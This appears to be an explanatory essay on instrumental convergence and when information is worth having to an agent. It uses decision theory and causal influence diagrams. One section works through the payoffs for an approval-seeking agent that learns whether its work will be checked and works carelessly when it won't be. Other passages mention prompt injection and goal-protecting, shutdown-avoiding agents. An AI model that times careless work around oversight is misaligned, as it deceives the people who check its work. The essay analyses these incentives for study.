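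The figure of two thirds holds for any distribution, uniform or not, in which each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite and there is no chance of an exact tie. However, it depends on the agent having the option to stay. Suppose outcome 3 is behind a third door and the agent has to open one of the three. Without a map, every door gives one chance in three of each outcome, and that lottery lies in the middle of the set the map provides. The map would then help every agent that has any preference, as the electricity did. How widely useful a piece of information is therefore depends on what agents can get without it.

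### What a small cost does

Now suppose that consulting the map lowers the utility of whatever outcome the agent reaches by an amount c. Agents like Z then stop taking the map, however small c is, so even a very small c reduces the probability that an agent takes it from 5/6 to just under 2/3.

More agents decline the map as its cost rises. For an agent that prefers one of the doors' outcomes to staying, the gain from the map is the smaller of two numbers: half the difference in value between outcomes 1 and 2, and the amount by which the better of them exceeds outcome 3. Agents like Y decline the map at low costs because they hardly care which door they open, while agents like X eventually decline it because staying is nearly as good as the better door's outcome. At a cost of 0.07, for example, Y declines the map, while X still takes it for a net gain of 0.03.

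The share of agents that still take the map is (1 − 2c)²(2 − c)/3, for costs between zero and one half.

| Cost of the map | Share of agents that take it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

The map stops being the majority's choice when getting it lowers an agent's utility by about 0.06, or 6% of the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes. The map's average value across the population is 5/48, or about 0.10, but most agents refuse it if getting it lowers their utility by that much. A minority of agents like W, who care a great deal about which door they open, raise the average.

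Once information has a cost, the uniform distribution matters too. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", which find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, from agents that are "hard to please", which find most outcomes nearly worthless. In the door example, an easy-to-please agent likes two outcomes and dislikes one. It can avoid the bad outcome without a map by staying if that outcome is behind a door and opening a door otherwise. A hard-to-please agent likes only one outcome, and if that outcome is behind a door, the map is worth about 0.5 to it. If the map costs 0.1, almost no easy-to-please agents would take it, compared with two thirds of hard-to-please agents. Both populations satisfy Tarsney's conditions, provided the draw leaves a tiny probability for other kinds of agent.

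The same difference makes it impossible to say in general which of two pieces of information agents would prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations is a convergent instrumental goal, using an example that fits the version with three doors. Suppose an agent can choose one outcome to ask about and get either a guarantee or a tip. The guarantee identifies a door that certainly does not lead to that outcome and is equally likely to lead to either of the other two outcomes. The tip identifies a door that leads to the chosen outcome with probability 0.6 and to each of the other two with probability 0.2.

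An agent that is easy to please will ask for a guarantee against its one bad outcome, because the guarantee is worth 1 to it and a tip is worth at most 0.8. An agent that is hard to please will ask for a tip about its one good outcome, because the tip is worth 0.6 to it and a guarantee is worth only 0.5. Without knowing the agents' goals, we can't say which they would ask for, although both kinds of agent would take either one if it were free and the only thing on offer.

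Tarsney thinks his results would predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any agent would give up a good deal to get such power. If future AI agents instead live among many others of comparable strength, as people do now, he expects the results to predict fairly little about their behaviour. Bostrom singles out a case like the first. He argues that an agent with far-reaching goals that is about to become the first superintelligence would put a very high value on improving its own reasoning.

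### Maps and birthday candles

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that some convergence claims are only trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course power is useful. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if an agent can have them without giving anything up, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will use candles or dance.

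Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but not empty. They show that an agent may be willing to give something up, or run some risk, to get a larger set of lotteries, and that it certainly will if the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one and what it must give up or risk is small enough. They also give a single proof for several separate claims about convergence, including those about survival and information. He adds that Gallow defines power in terms of the ends an agent happens to have, while his own definitions do not mention them.

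The reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it does not distinguish maps from candles. A free candle that nobody has to light adds to what an agent can do and takes nothing away, so it too is strictly convergent by Tarsney's definition. The difference is that the map benefits more agents. Suppose an agent can already have any one of nine outcomes and the candle adds a tenth. Only one agent in ten gains. A random agent takes the candle with probability 0.55 if it is free, and with probability 0.1 at most if it costs even a little. The corresponding figures for the map were 0.83 and 0.67. A convincing case for a convergent desire for information would need such figures for the situations that AI agents actually face, and neither Bostrom nor Tarsney supplies them.

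### From useful to pursued

In his definition, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would help it. Gallow rejects this inference. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Some people had suggested to him that the costs of such things would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. The same objection applies to the map calculation, which assumed the same cost for every agent, even though some agents might enjoy reading maps.

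Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires, and he allows it to care about how it reaches an outcome as well as which outcome it reaches. In a single choice between two acts with fixed consequences, this agent is equally likely to prefer either act. If it had no further choice to make after reading the map, it would be as likely to refuse to read it as to read it.

The map does lead to a further choice, however, and Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to favour options that leave more choices for later and acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while an act with a certain result is more often the best on offer (and more often the worst). Gallow remarks that an agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it cannot tell in advance what it will then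 decide. The door example differs because an agent about to read the map knows which outcome it will reach, even though it doesn't know which door it will open.

In the door example, suppose we count "outcome 1 with the map" and "outcome 1 without the map" as different outcomes, do the same for the other two, and draw all six utilities independently from the uniform distribution. The agent then takes a free map about 65% of the time, down from 83%. Gallow's assumptions therefore weaken the convergence in this case without removing it. He warns, though, that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent with a thousand other things to do may be unlikely to look for a map, even if it is more likely to do that than any one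 of the others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different problem with the inference, which is that agents have several goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

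Omohundro's list of ways to get information shows why this matters. An agent that wants to finish its task and also cares about privacy may be glad to read a public timetable but unwilling to open someone's letters. Expected utility theory can handle this by including the dislike of opening letters in the agent's utility function, which means the information in the letters is not free to the agent. Tarsney accepts that if agents can dislike an action strongly enough, no goal is absolutely convergent. But he thinks that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it as likely to like such actions as to dislike them, so on balance the agent may still lean towards whatever gives it more power.

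Thorstad doubts that counting possible goals can predict anything about real agents. He challenges a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, according to which agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them so few further states to reach. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same is conceding that the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

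The door example has the same weakness. If the agent can choose among ten tunes to listen to when it stays, and each tune counts as a separate outcome with its own independent utility, only one agent in six has its favourite outcome behind a door. The share that would accept a tiny loss to get the map falls from two thirds to one sixth, although the doors and the map have not changed. Figures like 5/6 therefore depend on how someone divides up the outcomes, as well as on what agents can do. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the related question of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts do not support the alarming versions of the convergence thesis. Bostrom's definition refers to raising the chances that a goal is realised, which is hard to apply to a machine that wants to calculate pi for ever. Tarsney avoids that difficulty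 by using expected utility.

Real agents also do not get their goals at random. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. We can imagine him with those values swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way, and increasing the number of crimes he could commit against her would not make him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same holds for an AI system that is reasonably capable of learning values and reasonably well trained. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with tools and a task to finish, but it suggests that such models can consider more than the one goal they have been told to pursue.

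Tarsney uses a random agent to represent an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals, and does not claim that the goals of future AI agents will be anything like random. An observer who knows how developers trained an agent knows more than this about its goals. For instance, training that rewards correct answers could make an agent look things up more readily than a random agent would, and training that penalises it for straying from its task could have the opposite effect.

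## When an agent is better off not knowing

In some situations, an agent would do better not to look things up, however much its training inclines it to. In each, one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem fails. Greater ability helps the agent in some of these situations but does little in others.

### When to stop looking

Acquiring most information takes time, if nothing else. Neth observes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a shopper need not read every review of a vacuum cleaner before buying one, and that a driver who sees a red light should brake without much thought. If the driver thinks for too long, she also loses the option of stopping before the light, whereas the theorem assumes that an agent has the same options after learning as before.

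An agent deciding whether to gather information also has to consider what else it could do. In Pettigrew's example, someone wondering about the weather can look out of the window, check an app, do both, or make a sandwich instead. Making the sandwich may have the highest expected utility.

Suppose the agent in the two-act example is no longer limited to one test and can keep buying them one at a time. Each test lowers the agent's utility by 3 units and is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Act A still yields 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and act B yields 50 in either. For each credence, the table compares stopping with buying another test and then continuing optimally.

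| Credence in state 1 | Best act now | Expected utility if it stops | Expected utility if it tests again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | A | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| 0.60 | A | 60 | 68.7 |
| 0.27 | B | 50 | 53.8 |
| 0.09 | B | 50 | 48.0 |

The agent starts with credence 0.6 in state 1 and buys a test. If the result points to state 1, the agent should stop and take A. If the result points to state 2, its credence falls to 0.27 and it should buy another test, which will either raise its credence back to 0.6 or lower it to 0.09. At 0.09 it should stop and take B. An agent that follows this rule expects 68.7, compared with 67 if it buys exactly one test and 60 if it buys none.

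An agent should stop gathering information when the next fact costs more than it is expected to add, counting the value of any further inquiry it makes worthwhile. At a credence of 0.86 in state 1, one more test could not change the agent's choice, because A would still be the better option after a result pointing to state 2. Two such results in a row would change it, and that possibility is worth about 2.9, so the agent should stop if each test costs 3 but continue if each costs 0.5. Even at 0.5 per test, it should stop by the time its credence in state 1 reaches 0.99, because perfect information is then worth only 0.5.

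Thinking also uses resources. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes a remark by Savage about someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Decision theory requires him to act on everything that follows from what he knows, so strictly he should compute the digit, even if this would cost more than he could win. Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the cost of computation would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

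Facts can also distract an agent. Savage's proof relied on a person's freedom to ignore an observation, and ignoring something can take effort. Text that a language-model agent reads goes into its context, where even irrelevant text can affect what the agent does next.

A highly capable AI agent could read faster than a person and might make better use of what it read, so it would have reason to look further before stopping. It would still face the trade-off, because it could not use the same computing time for anything else. If the machine that calculates pi spends an hour on research, it gives up an hour's worth of digits, so the research is worthwhile only if it speeds up the remaining work enough to more than make up for them.

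### When others can see what an agent knows

Good's theorem assumes that learning changes only what the agent knows. This assumption often fails when other agents are watching. Wheeler gives an example from the economist Martin Osborne, which we can picture as a game with two drawers, one containing money and the other empty. Ben can share with Anna or open a drawer, and Anna can trust Ben or play safe. They choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's.

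| | Ben shares | Ben opens the full drawer | Ben opens the empty drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Anna plays safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |

If neither knows which drawer is full, sharing is Ben's best choice whatever Anna does. If she trusts him, sharing gives him 2 and guessing gives him 1.5 on average. If she plays safe, sharing gives him 1 and guessing gives him 0.75 on average. Anna can work this out, so she trusts him and each of them gets 2.

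Now suppose Ben learns which drawer is full, and Anna knows he has. Opening the full drawer is then his best move whatever she does, so she plays safe and he gets only 1.5. If he had learned it in secret, she would have trusted him and he would have got 3. The information is useful to Ben, but he loses more from Anna's response than he gains from the drawer.

George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, which Wheeler also describes, has the same structure. A dealer knows which of his cars are bad, and his customers know that he knows. They may buy nothing because they are afraid of paying a good car's price for a bad one. Dealers have responded by offering warranties, but in principle they could also win back their customers by knowing as little about the cars as the customers do.

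Bostrom allows for such cases when he lists the idealisations behind the claim that information never has negative value. One is that agents are not "transparent to other agents". An agent is transparent if others can see what it knows or wants, and they may then treat it differently when it learns something.

An agent can be better off not reading threats. Suppose a blackmailer has to spend 1 to send a threat, and an agent that reads it will pay him 10 to avoid a loss of 30. If the blackmailer can see that the agent never opens messages from strangers, he has no reason to send one. This policy saves the agent 10, and the agent should keep it unless the messages it misses are worth more.

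Knowledge can also prevent agreements. Two firms might agree to share the proceeds of a mine before anyone surveys it, but neither would sign if it knew that the other had already seen the survey. Bostrom suggests that an agent could win other agents' trust by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting them verify that it has this goal. An agent that cannot prove this may instead have to prove that it lacks the relevant information.

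Intelligence alone does not remove this problem, because the harm comes from how others respond. An AI agent may be more transparent than a person, since its harness can record every search it makes and every file it opens. It would avoid the problem if it could look in secret, if it could bind itself not to exploit what it found, or if it had no rivals. Bostrom thinks that if a superintelligent agent cannot rule out rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

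### News that comes before the insurance

News can hurt people even when they have no wish to exploit each other. Suppose one of two people will receive 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances. Both are risk-averse, and their utility is the square root of the money they receive. If they agree in advance to pool the money, each gets 50 for certain, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If somebody announces the winner before they agree, the winner has no reason to share. Before such an announcement, each therefore expects an average utility of 5, from an even chance of 10 or 0. Each would give up as much as half of their 50 to prevent the announcement, since √25 is also 5.

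This is a small version of an argument in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded, because the announcement would leave them with risks they could no longer insure against.

The announcement does no harm if the two people have already signed a binding agreement. Hirshleifer also accepts that public information has a real benefit when people can use it to change what they produce. For example, if the person who is going to receive nothing could use the warning to earn more than about 17 elsewhere, both people would be better off on average with the announcement than with pooling. *The Two Faces of Information* presents an economic model that includes both effects, in which public news helps people prepare for shocks but makes it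 harder for them to share risks.

If one of the two secretly learns the result, she can keep the 100 when she has won and pool when she has lost. This raises her expected utility from 7.07 to 8.54 and lowers the other person's to 3.54. But if he finds out that she knows, he will take her offer to pool as a sign that he has won, and he will refuse it. Both are then back at an expected utility of 5.

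In Hirshleifer's model of people who trade claims to future corn, one person's private knowledge of the future raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if she can speculate before the news gets out. Expected utility does not rise if everyone gets the same news. He compares this to a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces information worth $5 to society. Several owners may still pay for it together if each is convinced that their own horse is the fastest. An agent can therefore have good reason to seek information that would not help a group, or would even harm it.

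Whether the Hirshleifer effect harms an agent depends on the agent's goals, so high capability alone does not guarantee protection. An agent whose utility is proportional to money would expect 50 with or without pooling, so the announcement would not make it worse off. A risk-averse agent could protect itself by making its agreements before the announcement, but only if others were still willing to sign.

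### Rules of choice that favour ignorance

So far, the agents have all maximised expected utility and assigned a single credence to each possibility. Agents that follow other rules of choice can end up avoiding free information even when nobody else is involved.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles in each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

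Suppose the agent can first find out which urn the coin selected. It knows nothing about the marbles in that particular urn, and many philosophers think an agent with so little evidence may have a range of credences instead of a single number. Whichever urn it hears about, its credence in black then changes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, and its estimate of the bet's value becomes the range between −1 and 3. If it follows the cautious rule of picking the option with the highest minimum expected utility, it will now refuse the bet and get nothing. It would therefore pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out.

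Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee. One member thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another thinks they are all in the second. Either would welcome the news if she could place the bet alone, because she would know what to do with it. But neither can be sure how the committee will act after hearing it.

They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better by every credence in the range. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. By contrast, an agent with a single credence of one half in black for each urn would take the bet in any case, so the news would neither help nor harm it.

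Risk aversion can have a similar effect. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent can give the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. A simple version squares that probability. In the two-act example, act A is then worth 0.6² × 100 = 36, so the agent prefers the certain 50 from B.

Suppose the agent can take a free test that is right 70% of the time. A result pointing to state 1 would raise its credence in that state to about 0.78 and the value of A to about 60, so it would switch to A. Before taking the test, it faces a 0.42 chance of 100, a 0.46 chance of 50 and a 0.12 chance of nothing. It has a 0.88 chance of at least 50 and a 0.42 chance of 50 more, so it values this prospect at 0.88² × 50 + 0.42² × 50, or about 47.5. This is less than the 50 it gets without the test, so it skips the test. An agent that maximised expected utility would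 value the same prospect at 65. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak says that in such cases the gains from accurate evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

Some human choices fit theories of this kind. The economist Maurice Allais claimed that many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, and Pettigrew shows that in one of the two choices, anyone with both preferences will want to avoid a free clue about which lottery ticket they hold.

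Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's act as evidence about the state of the world, produces another exception. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

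*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box unless it pays them $1. An evidential agent that sees the contents will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $989,999 if it pays not to look and takes only the closed box, so it pays. A causal agent would take both boxes either way, so it would keep its dollar.

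Isaacs and Levinstein think this case does limited damage to evidential decision theory, because the dollar buys the agent some control over its later choice. In their own example, paying gives no such control. A prisoner sees a red light, which is a 90% reliable sign that his captors will torture him. For $1 he can rig the light so that it will be red in any later round, and his captors will then erase his memory of the decision. Paying cannot make him safer, but it makes a red light less alarming, so under evidential decision theory he should pay. This verdict relies on a disputed view of how to reason when one does not know which round one is in.

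A common reply to apparent exceptions is that the information was not really free. In Bradley and Steele's example, someone is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* when another person offers to reveal the murderer. The answer costs no money, but hearing it would spoil the book. The same reply applies to Osborne's game and the insurance case, where the news changes what other people do. It applies partly to Newcomb's problem, because an evidential agent treats its own decision to look as evidence that the closed box is empty.

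The reply does not work for the urns or the 70% test, where learning changes neither the payoffs nor the state of the world. Bradley and Steele reject counting evidence as free only if the agent's own decision theory would never recommend paying to avoid it, because Good's definition of free evidence seems to them intuitive and applicable to many decision theories. The narrower definition would make it trivially true that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence.

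If Omohundro is right that self-improving systems would come to maximise expected utility, a highly capable agent would abandon the cautious and risk-weighted rules and so avoid the losses they cause. But Bradley and Steele don't consider imprecise credences irrational, so a more intelligent agent might still have them. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent would do best to commit in advance to taking one box whatever it saw, and an agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure might be able to do this. Such problems may also be less far-fetched for AI agents than for people, because a predictor could run a copy of the agent's program.

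### Misleading evidence and changed goals

Even an agent that maximises expected utility with single credences can have good reason to refuse free information. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update properly, and Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. A stroke, for example, could damage anyone's reasoning. This doubt can justify refusing the information even if the agent never in fact makes a mistake.

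Suppose the agent with the free 80% test thinks it might draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Following the test correctly is worth 70, doing the opposite of what it indicates is worth 40, and choosing without it is worth 60. The agent should therefore decline the test if it thinks it has more than a one in three chance of reading the result backwards. Neth thinks such doubts can explain why people sometimes turn down medical tests.

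True statements can predictably mislead an agent that does not consider how they were chosen. In an example from Pettigrew, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can ask him before deciding whether to take a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Without asking, it expects to lose a third of a unit by gambling, so it declines. If it asks and updates only on the content of the answer, its credence in teal rises to one half whatever he says, so it always gambles and is worse off on average than if it had not asked.

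An agent that knew the owner's rule would do better. It would recognise that "teal or ochre" means ochre and gamble only after hearing "rose or teal", so asking would be worth a third of a unit. A capable agent can avoid being misled by many sources by treating a statement as evidence about the speaker as well as the subject. It should also treat the choices it is offered as evidence. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds for an agent that does not know which decision it will face, provided it learns what it can from being offered that decision.

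This defence has limits, because the other party may understand the agent's weaknesses better than the agent does. Language-model agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. An agent that cannot reliably resist such instructions may be better off not reading the page, even if most of its content is true and useful.

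Some information could change what an agent wants. Bradley and Steele give the example of Odysseus, who knew that the sirens' song would make him want to leap into the sea. His crew avoided the information by blocking their ears with wax. Odysseus wanted to hear the song, so he made listening safe by having the crew tie him to the mast, which took away his option to leap.

Bostrom argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals, because an agent that loses a goal will probably stop working towards it. Suppose the sand-counting machine expects to achieve 100 units' worth of counting. Reading a certain book would raise this to 110, but has a 20% chance of making the machine abandon its goal. Reading the book is then worth 0.8 × 110 = 88 units by the machine's present goal, which is less than 100, so it should not read it. It should read the book only if the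 risk is below one in eleven.

A more intelligent agent would still have this reason, and might be better at spotting material that could change its goals. It might also have safer ways to read. Bostrom notes that software agents could copy themselves exactly, so an agent might have a copy read the book first and then check whether the copy still cared about sand.

An agent might also be unsure what its final goals are. Bostrom thinks that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what they value, and they want to be able to correct their beliefs about this. Such an agent has reason to seek information that reveals what it already wants and to avoid information that would change what it wants, though it may be unable to tell which kind it has found before reading it.

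## How to tell which facts are worth having

An agent has to decide whether to look something up before it knows what it will find. In principle it can calculate the value of information for every fact it might learn, but it needs all the relevant probabilities and utilities. People who want to predict an AI agent's behaviour usually know much less. They can still rule out many facts as not worth learning if they know which things in the agent's situation affect which others.

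### Drawing a decision

A causal influence diagram represents a decision as nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. A chance node stands for something the agent does not choose, such as the weather. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and a utility node for something it is trying to maximise. An arrow normally means that one thing directly affects another, but an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the thing at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

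*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that aims to make a person fit by recommending how many calories to eat. The right amount depends on how active the person is, which the system can't measure directly. It can see a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone.

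| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Physical activity → fitness | Exercise affects fitness |
| Physical activity → step count | Exercise raises the count |
| Tracker software → step count | The software affects how accurate the count is |
| Step count → estimated distance | The tracker calculates distance from steps |
| Step count → calorie advice | The system sees the count before it decides |
| Estimated distance → calorie advice | The system sees the estimate before it decides |
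| Calorie advice → fitness | The advice affects fitness |

Calorie advice is the decision node, fitness is the utility node, and the other four are chance nodes. The diagram contains no numbers, so the same arrows could describe a very accurate tracker or a nearly useless one.

Researchers still use these diagrams. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of eliciting an AI model's knowledge.

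*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and others, measures the value of information by comparing the best expected utility an agent can reach when it observes a fact before deciding with the best it can reach when it doesn't. A fact the agent observes is material if losing it would lower that best expected utility. If someone pays an agent 1 for calling a fair coin toss correctly, seeing the coin first raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so the coin is material and seeing it is worth 0.5.

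### Following the information

Causes act only in the direction of the arrows, but information can travel both ways. Rain makes the ground wet, so wet ground is evidence of rain. Whether one thing is evidence about another also depends on what the agent already knows. The rules for working this out from a diagram, called d-separation, depend on three patterns, all of which appear in the fitness example.

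In a chain, one thing affects a second, which affects a third. For example, physical activity affects the step count, which affects the estimated distance. The estimate is evidence about activity only for someone who has not seen the step count, because observing the middle of a chain closes the path between its ends.

In a fork, one thing affects two others. Physical activity affects both the step count and fitness, which makes the step count evidence about fitness. If the system could observe physical activity itself, this path would close too.

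A collider works the other way round, because observing a common effect, or something further down the arrows from it, opens a path that was previously closed. For example, the tracker's software and the person's activity both affect the step count. Without the count, knowing about the software gives no evidence about activity. But once a system sees a count of 12,000 steps, it becomes useful to know whether the software counts too many, because that would mean the person had been less active than the count suggests.

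Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. In that case, given what the agent has already observed, learning one gives it no further information about the other, whatever the probabilities are.

The criterion for a single decision follows from these rules. A diagram allows a fact to have value if and only if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, an open path remains between the fact and a utility that the decision can affect. In symbols, for a fact X that the decision D does not influence, the condition is

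X ⊥̸ U | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X},

where U is the set of utilities that D can affect, Pa(D) is what the agent observes before choosing, and ⊥̸ means "is not d-separated from".

In the fitness example, the step count passes because it has an open path to fitness through physical activity. The estimated distance fails because its only paths to fitness run through the step count or the decision. Physical activity and the tracker's software both pass, although the system observes neither. According to Everitt and colleagues, when an unobserved fact passes, it can mean that the agent will infer it from what it observes, as the system infers activity from steps. If the diagram leaves something out, the agent may also find a way to observe the fact directly. Their example is a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

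The argument for the criterion has two parts. If no open path remains, learning the fact can't change how good the agent expects any of its acts to be, so it can't improve the choice. If an open path does remain, we can always choose probabilities and payoffs that make the fact valuable. In the simplest case, the fact is a coin toss and the agent earns 1 for matching it. When the path includes a collider, the fact can be valuable because it lets the agent interpret another observation. Suppose the agent has to guess how a hidden coin landed and sees only whether it matches a second coin. That observation is useless until the agent also sees the second coin, which lets it work out how the hidden one landed.

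The "if" half shows only that some set of numbers would give the fact value, and those numbers may be nothing like the real ones. The criterion therefore identifies facts that could have value, but not how much they have. It also covers only one decision, and only facts that the decision does not influence. For example, the system can't base its advice on the fitness that will result from that advice. A fact can also meet the criterion even if the agent has no way to get it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot, who would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if its altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

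### Will anyone check the work?

Suppose an agent that wants approval can do a task carefully or carelessly, and there is a 0.5 probability that someone will check the result. Careful work earns moderate approval whether or not anyone checks, perhaps because it is slow. Careless work earns full approval if nobody checks it and none if somebody does.

| | Check (probability 0.5) | No check (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
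|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Careless work | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that doesn't know whether there will be a check should work carefully, which gives a payoff of 0.7. If it finds out in advance, it should work carefully when there will be a check and carelessly otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 0.85. Finding out is therefore worth the difference, 0.15.

In the diagram, arrows run from the check and from the work to approval, so the criterion allows knowing about the check to have value. If the agent wants only good work, the utility node is instead the quality of the work, and no arrow runs to it from the check. Careful work is then best whether or not anyone looks at it, so knowing about the check has no value, whatever the probabilities are.

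Even when the path from the check to approval is open, knowing about the check can have zero value to an agent that wants both approval and quality. Suppose the agent weights the two equally, and careful work scores 1 for quality while careless work scores 0. Careful work is then worth 0.85 to the agent and unchecked careless work only 0.5, so it works carefully whatever it learns about the check. Knowing about the check has value only when approval's share of the total weight exceeds about 77%. At 90%, that value is 0.085.

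The check can also matter to the agent that wants only good work, if the check affects the work. Suppose careful work takes all day, and a check would interrupt it and make it useless. Careless work takes an hour, so the agent always finishes before any check.

| Quality of the result | Check (probability 0.5) | No check (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
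| Careless work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without warning, the agent should work carefully, for an expected score of 0.5. If it knows in advance whether there will be a check, it can do the quick version on days with a check and the careful version on other days, for an average of 0.7. The fact is worth 0.2, more than it was worth to the agent that wanted approval. If the agent could save its work and resume after the check, careful work would score 1 either way and the fact would lose its value again.

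An agent that wants approval and an agent that wants good work would both look up the schedule of checks. The first would work carefully when it expects a check, and the second when it expects to be left alone. Someone who saw only the lookup could not tell which agent had made it.

Everitt and colleagues find the same difficulty in a dispute about university admissions. Two universities might both consider an applicant's choice of department but not the applicant's gender. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. Only the second has a reason to learn an applicant's gender, although both use the same information to make their decisions.

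### Knowing, responding and controlling

An agent that would gain from knowing a fact may be unable to act on it, and may have no reason to change it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, separates these ideas with the example of Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass. Mr Jones also sees whether his newspaper has arrived, but he can't see the groundwater level. The table applies the paper's distinctions to his decision, assuming that groundwater affects the grass.

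| | Would he gain from knowing it? | Would his decision respond to it? | Would he gain from controlling it? | Does his decision give him useful control of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Yes, through the forecast | Yes | No |
| Groundwater | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Newspaper | No | No | No | No |
| Greenness of the grass | It comes too late | No | Yes | Yes |

A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision. The diagram allows this only if the variable affects an observation that could itself have value. Response incentives can be desirable, because people want an AI agent to respond when they correct it. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, note that if a human's corrective instruction does not reach the agent through any material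 observation, some optimal policy ignores it.

The value of control is what the agent would gain if it could set a variable as it liked. A chess program would gain from making its opponent resign at once, but no legal move does that. An instrumental control incentive is narrower because it requires the agent's decision to affect its utility through the variable. The diagram must therefore contain a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility. A chess program has such an incentive to capture its opponent's queen.

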